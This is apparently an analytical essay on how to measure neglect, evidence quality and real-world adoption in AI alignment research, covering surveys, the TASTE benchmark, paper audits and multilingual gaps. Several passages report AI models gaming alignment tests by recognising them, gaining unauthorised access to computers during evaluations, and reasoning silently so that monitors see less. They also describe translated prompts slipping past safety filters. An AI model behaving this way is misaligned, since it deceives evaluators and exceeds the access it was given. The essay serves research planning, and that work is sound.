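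The question should ask experts to divide the field's whole effort among topics, because papers show where past effort went. If asked to divide only the next $10 million, experts might reasonably put it all into a single neglected topic. Experts will consider both importance and tractability when dividing effort, but only importance when dividing up the total risk from AI. Asking for both would show whether an expert gives a topic few points because it hardly matters or because more work on it would achieve little.

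The investigator would also have to choose the order of comparison. Putting importance first, as Schmallenbach and colleagues did for disease, is better for finding neglect. This order raises the divergence from the average in the table from 0.06 to 0.10.

People who divide points tend to spread them over whatever options they see. If the list has ten lines for interpretability and one for multi-agent safety, interpretability will probably receive more points than it would on a single line. The investigator could show some experts this list and others a shorter one with a single line for interpretability, then measure how much their answers differ. Hiding the current number of papers until everyone had answered would also help, because experts who saw it might only adjust it slightly.

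### Whether the raters are independent of the field

Expert ratings depend more on past attention than disease burden does. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of areas mainly from existing literature, then recruited respondents largely by inviting first authors whose papers they had cited as examples of each area. Respondents then chose which categories to rate.

This process can hide neglect. A topic with no papers has no authors to invite and may not appear on the list. Respondents, most of whom worked on topics that were included, suggested 16 missing research directions. A little-known topic may appear on the list but attract few raters. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 of the 105 areas because fewer than three people had rated their importance or their tractability. This was a sensible precaution against noise, but the dropped areas could include both unimportant topics and important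 ones that hardly anyone studies.

The areas that remain may have inflated scores, since people who choose a specialty usually think it matters. If researchers in every specialty inflated their scores equally, the ranking would stay the same. But a researcher who picks an unpopular topic over a popular one may need to believe in it more strongly, and in that case the unpopular topics would have the most inflated scores. The high ratings for multi-agent research could therefore mean that the topic is neglected or that its researchers are especially committed to it. The answers were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favored their own work.

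Some details of the survey make it less likely that respondents generally inflated the scores of their own areas. O'Brien and colleagues spread their invitations roughly evenly across the categories and invited 45 more people when some categories received few answers. Respondents gave about ten assessments each, so most must have rated areas outside their own narrow specialty, though usually within the same category. Respondents who chose to rate the theory of deep learning gave its areas low scores for preventing severe harm.

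To test for favoritism, an investigator could assign research areas to raters at random, record each rater's specialty, and compare insiders' ratings of each area with outsiders'. Suppose multi-agent researchers gave their subject 4.6 and everyone else gave it 3.6, while interpretability received 4.4 from insiders and 4.3 from outsiders. The apparent gap would then come from who answered the survey. But outsiders know less about a topic and may rely on its reputation, which depends on how much attention it gets. O'Brien and colleagues suggest either sampling more broadly or asking respondents for their specialties in a future survey.

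Incident records would depend less on researchers' opinions. An investigator could measure the money, privacy or lives lost to each kind of AI failure, much as health statisticians count deaths. This would work best for frequent harms such as fraud. It would give zero weight to any disaster that has not yet happened, so on its own it would reproduce the streetlight effect. Records of near misses, such as a dangerous action that a human stopped, would extend the method to rarer harms if companies reported them consistently.

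Forecasts can cover events that have never happened, and they can later be checked against what happened. The MIT panel's estimates run to 2030. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, there would be only a 15% chance of reaching the end of the period without one. Several years without a catastrophe would suggest that the panel had been too pessimistic, although the overlap between risks makes this weaker evidence. Forecasts about the more distant future are much harder to check. The summit's attendees put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at anywhere from 5% to 95%, and none of these estimates can be scored in time to guide today's budgets.

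The forecasts would be most useful for dividing research effort if they were conditional. A forecaster could estimate the chance of a particular disaster with and without the field spending an extra $100 million on monitoring. The difference between the two estimates combines importance and tractability in one number. But only one of the two futures will happen, so nobody can check the difference directly.

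### How well people and models judge proposals

All these methods assume that experts can tell more valuable research from less valuable research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something close to this in *TASTE*. To learn whether AI models could judge safety research proposals, they first had to find out how often experienced people agreed with each other.

A language model wrote 135 proposals, three in answer to each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

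Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterward across all judgments. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgments that researchers had discussed and marked as strongly confident, where it reached 68%. It rose further when the scores also had to differ by at least two points.

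Baig and colleagues kept the clearest cases as a benchmark of 92 pairs, and they estimate that researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, Cohen's kappa is 0.54 for these pairs and 0.06 for the first, unfiltered judgments. The 77% is therefore weak evidence about research judgment in general, because it comes from the cases on which people were most likely to agree.

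The researchers' low initial agreement should make readers cautious about averages of three or seven ratings. It does not mean that experts would also disagree about broad topics. One model wrote all the proposals, and Baig and colleagues had already discarded the weaker ones, so the researchers were probably often choosing between proposals of similar quality. A commenter on *TASTE* also pointed out that each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal.

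In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct both problems. In 23%, the two researchers had different factual expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. A single overall score hides this last kind of disagreement, which is a reason for surveys to ask about importance and tractability separately.

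Models did worse than the researchers. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark on 60% of pairs, and most of the others were close to chance. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question, although raters were instructed not to focus on this.

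The comparison also favored people because the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not, as another commenter on *TASTE* objected. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents. An investigator can use a language model to sort thousands of papers by topic, but these results don't support letting one decide how much each topic matters.

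A survey that asked experts to divide a budget could adopt the discussions and the confidence ratings. But keeping only the confident answers, like dropping areas with few raters, would remove much of the evidence about the topics most likely to be neglected, because few people are confident about a topic that hardly anyone studies.

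## Auditing the evidence in alignment papers and tracking its use, 2025 to 2026

Sample audits and translation studies do not need an estimate of how much each topic matters, so disagreement among experts hinders them less. In psychology, auditors record who took part in each study. An auditor of alignment research can record what kinds of evidence each paper uses and which languages and models it covers.

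### Evidence from benchmarks and from people

Silva and Oduro sorted conference papers by topic and also recorded each paper's methods and evidence. They used a language model to assign these labels from titles and abstracts, and a paper could have more than one.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores calculated automatically | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
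| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits of systems | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The 0.8% for deployed systems is about 17 safety papers in six years. Nearly all safety researchers report scores that a computer can calculate, such as the share of attacks a model resists, and very few study what happens when people use a product.

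The gap between the two columns comes partly from definitions and the mix of topics. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, usually from systems that are already in use or could be, so ethics papers were bound to contain more evidence of this kind. Interpretability is the largest safety topic, and only 2% of its abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 46% of abstracts on auditing and third-party evaluation.

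It is fairer to judge each paper's evidence against what the paper claims. A paper that explains how a toy network stores facts makes no claim about commercial chatbots, so it doesn't need data from one. If a paper recommends a filter for public use, it implies that the filter will work in commercial chatbots, and a benchmark score is weak support for that. An auditor could read a sample of papers, record the claim and the evidence in each, and count the mismatches.

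The figures for rare kinds of evidence are also uncertain, because Silva and Oduro do not report how often a second model agreed with these labels. Their count misses any paper that used data from a deployed product but did not mention it in the abstract.

### Languages

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from language processing conferences and workshops held from 2020 to 2024. English-only papers outnumbered papers on other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Even widely spoken languages with plenty of available text received little attention.

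The lead of English-only papers over all others, counted in papers, grows with the field even if their share stays the same. If that share had always been 75%, the lead would have grown from 5 papers to 83 as the total rose from 10 to 166. The figures show that much more safety work now exists for English than for other languages, but not that other languages' share of the work has fallen.

About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never name the language they studied, so a reader may assume that the results apply to all languages. Psychologists did something similar when they tested American students and wrote about "people".

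Yong and colleagues found papers by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety", so they missed relevant work that used other words. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticizes their review and two others for not following a formal review procedure and for grouping African languages under the general label "low-resource", meaning languages with little available data.

Counting the languages a dataset claims to cover can also give too favorable a picture. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French. For each language, it checked where the data came from, how people labeled it, whether the labelers agreed, and whether others could get and use the data. Claims about a whole multilingual collection often did not hold for individual languages in it.

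The narrow range of languages matters because safety results differ between languages. Yong and colleagues include harmlessness scores that change with the language of the prompt, though the models are now old. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) cites several studies in which translating a harmful request into a less-studied language got it past filters designed mainly for English. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) reviews research in which training a model in English to avoid biased and toxic output carried over only partly to other languages. How well it carries over depends on how much text in the other language was in the model's initial training data.

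Some of the measured differences may come from the tests. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* points out that a model may write poorly in its weaker languages, and a safety test can wrongly score bad grammar as bad behavior.

Testing each language in proportion to its share of users would be too weak a standard for deliberate misuse. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in English and 80% in Hausa, and 1% of its users write in Hausa. The average refusal rate is 98.8%, close to the English rate. But anyone who wants a harmful answer can translate the request into Hausa, so the relevant figure is 80%. To stop misuse, safety researchers should therefore look for the language in which the model does worst, however few people speak it.

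Results can also differ between dialects of one language. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that toxicity filters, methods for removing toxic language, and alignment training harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. They classified all of these papers as ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. The definitions of the two classes explain some of this split, but a researcher who reads only safety papers will still miss evidence about the side effects of safety methods.

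### Models

Silva and Oduro did not record which models the papers studied. An auditor who wanted to do so would need each model's name, size and release date, and would have to compare the models with a set that fits the paper's claim. That set would be the most widely used models for a claim about current users, and the most capable models available for a claim about dangerous abilities.

Results from old models are a poor guide when the behavior being studied changes as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a paper found a safety monitor reliable because it could read an older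 model's reasoning, that result may overstate how well the monitor works on current models.

Some research on small or old models is still useful. Testing several sizes of the same model can show whether an effect grows, shrinks or stays the same as the model gets larger. If it stays the same, the small model is probably a good substitute for the larger ones. An audit should therefore record the range of models in each paper as well as the strongest one.

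### Before and after release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined what five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of their 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 were about safety and reliability. The paper concluded that company researchers increasingly concentrate on alignment and testing before release, and give little attention to how products affect people afterward.

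Strauss and colleagues' starkest figures come from a keyword search for eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, which matched only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. But these are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which are not about safety. They also give the share of papers in each area that they classified as safety research. Those shares imply roughly 110 safety papers across the eight areas, or about 16% of the safety and reliability total after they divided the credit for joint papers between institutions.

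The search terms probably missed some relevant work. The terms listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper that mentions only doctors and patients might not match. Strauss and colleagues found 22 papers on behavioral risks and none on addiction or on relationships with chatbots. Their terms for these risks include "addictive" and "persuasive", but none about companionship or loneliness.

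Research done before release is also hard to separate from research done after it. Strauss and colleagues defined alignment as work done before release and gave each paper only one category. They then used two language models to sort the papers on testing and evaluation more finely. Between 15% and 35% of these papers dealt substantively with systems in use, with a roughly even split between companies and universities, but the models left many papers unclassified. The shortage of research on systems in use does not seem to be specific to companies, at least for testing.

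They also excluded system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and known problems. Companies acknowledge some risks in system cards, such as persuasion, that they seldom cover in papers, so the count measures published research rather than everything companies have disclosed.

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publish findings that could harm sales or help someone sue them. Universities, by contrast, lack the data to study deployed systems. Even Anthropic's Clio, a system for analyzing how people use Claude, covered the consumer app but not business customers who connected their own software to the model. If missing data is the main cause, university papers on deployed systems should increase after a company releases usage records. If they don't, a lack of interest or reward is a more likely explanation.

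### What ten papers can establish

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for five good research practices. Four were about training models with human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

| Practice | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
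| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

Navaie considers the lack of independent verification the most informative result, and argues that the practice cannot be common. When an auditor finds no cases among n papers, the upper end of this kind of interval is

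3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

which gives 28% for ten papers. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited independent verification, there would be about a 6% chance of finding none in ten. If a tenth did, the chance would be 35%. The pilot is therefore good evidence that most papers do not have independent verification, but it can't distinguish a practice that is absent from one found in every tenth paper. Lowering the upper end to 5% would take 73 papers without a single case. Navaie coded the pilot alone, and plans a full study of at least 30 papers with two coders.

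The figure in the first row depends on the mix of papers in the sample. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case results, and none of the other six did. If eight of the ten papers had been on those topics, the figure would have been 80%, even if reporting habits in every specialty had stayed the same.

The test for verification is also hard for a new paper to pass. The paper had to cite an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its own central claim, and other teams usually cannot start this work until the paper appears. An investigator has to look at what happened after publication to find out how often they do it.

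### Following papers into use

A translation study of alignment research could borrow its design from medicine, with AI developers in place of doctors and regulators. A workable version has four steps:

1. Choose a cohort by year and topic, before checking what became of the papers.
2. Define the kinds of use. Replication means that a different team obtained the same result on a stronger model than the original one. Use in evaluation means that a developer applied the method to a model it released. Use in training or monitoring means that the method helped to shape a released model or to watch its behavior.
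3. Search later papers, system cards and developers' posts for each use. Two people should do this separately, and record the date and the passage that supports each decision.
4. Calculate the share of papers that reached each kind of use within a fixed time, and compare topics.

The investigator should also record failed replications, to distinguish papers that failed to replicate from papers nobody has tried to replicate. Papers may go through the stages out of order. For example, a company may use a method in training before any outside team has repeated the experiment.

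A cohort of interpretability papers already exists. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of the 2025 catalogue by Arb Research, lists 33 papers on reverse engineering, 11 on detecting lies and deception, and 9 on extracting what a model knows but doesn't reveal. Because the catalogue favors visible work, the investigator should add a random sample of conference papers to check how much this affects the results.

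These groups are too small to reveal anything but large differences. Suppose developers adopted 3 of the 33 reverse-engineering papers and 3 of the 11 on deception. The rates would be 9% and 27%, but even if both topics had the same underlying chance of adoption, a gap at least this large in favor of the deception papers would appear about 15% of the time. An investigator would need to combine several years of papers.

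*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes one of the well-documented uses. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well on alignment tests, mainly because it had become better at recognizing tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. This meets the definition of use in a released model's evaluation, because the method changed what the developer learned about the model.

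According to Lindsey's update, Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into investigating incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of its situation drove its decisions. The three definitions cover only evaluation, training and monitoring, so a search based on them would miss this work. The protocol therefore needs a separate entry for incident investigations.

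### Why adoption is hard to count

Secrecy is the most serious obstacle, because companies probably disclose a larger share of their uses in some topics than in others. If the share were the same in every topic, the recorded rates would be too low but an investigator could still compare topics fairly. Suppose developers use a quarter of the papers on interpretability and a quarter of those on safeguards, but disclose 80% of their uses for interpretability and 20% for safeguards, because details of a filter could help attackers. The recorded rates would be 20% and 5%, and safeguards research would appear to be rarely used. Confidential interviews with staff could help correct this, if companies allowed them.

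A company that hires a researcher or buys a startup may also use their research without citing the papers or leaving any other public record. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks about buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability startup. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

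A short follow-up period favors practical work. By December 2026, papers from 2025 had been out for between 11 and 23 months. Lindsey's team now gives more weight to research that it expects to influence safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, so many of its results could appear in a count over that period. The team's older aim, a full account of how neural networks work, could take much longer to become useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar shift by DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems. If funders rewarded early adoption, they could speed up this shift without knowing whether the abandoned work would have been more valuable.

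Credit is hard to assign because methods develop over many papers. The technique used on Sonnet 4.5 is a form of steering, in which researchers add or subtract a pattern of internal activity to change a model's behavior. An investigator could credit the first paper on steering, the paper that made it practical, or the one whose code Anthropic's researchers used. The adoption rate will be higher if the investigator credits all of them than if only papers that the developer cites are counted, so the investigator should publish both figures.

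Finally, developers may adopt a method for commercial reasons. Strauss and colleagues define alignment broadly, to include making a system functional and helpful, and note that applied alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. A method that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use could spread quickly even if it did nothing to prevent serious harm. The investigator should look for evidence that each adopted method reduced a specific failure, and report the methods that have such evidence separately.

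### Which reported failures receive research

The adoption protocol starts with papers, so it can't detect problems that nobody has studied. An investigator can find some of these by starting with the failures that developers describe in system cards and looking for papers on them. Geneticists used a similar method when they traced genes from experiments to abstracts to find the stage at which neglected genes were left out.

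Some of these failures turn out to matter. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards against hacking for the tests, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup gave the models internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models' behavior that Anthropic had described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

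An investigator would run the test by listing the failures in several developers' cards and checking whether outside researchers published on each one within, say, 18 months. The investigator would then check whether anyone tested a remedy and whether a later card reports its use. The table gives invented results for 60 equally serious failures, half of which outsiders can reproduce on a public model.

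| Stage | Outsiders can reproduce it | Outsiders cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Described in a system card | 30 | 30 |
| Studied by outside researchers | 15 | 5 |
| Remedy tested | 9 | 3 |
| Remedy used by a developer | 3 | 1 |

In this example, outsiders study half of the failures they can reproduce and a sixth of the others. In both groups, researchers then test a remedy for 60% of the failures they study, and developers use a third of those remedies. The streetlight effect therefore arises only when outsiders choose what to study, and developers could reduce it by giving outsiders access to the models or records that show the failures. If the losses instead came at the last stage, when developers decide whether to use a remedy, more access would do little.

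A paper that appears after a system card is not necessarily a response to it, because researchers may already have been studying the problem. The investigator should compare the number of papers on each failure before and after the card, then compare that change with the trend for similar failures that no card had mentioned. A vague description such as "motivated reasoning" could cover many kinds of behavior, so two people should separately decide which papers match it.

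Developers also choose which failures to disclose, and they can disclose only those they have noticed. An investigator could partly check for omissions by comparing incident reports with earlier system cards. Any failure missing from the cards was lost before the first stage in the table, before outside researchers could choose it. For example, in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Alignment* page also lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use.
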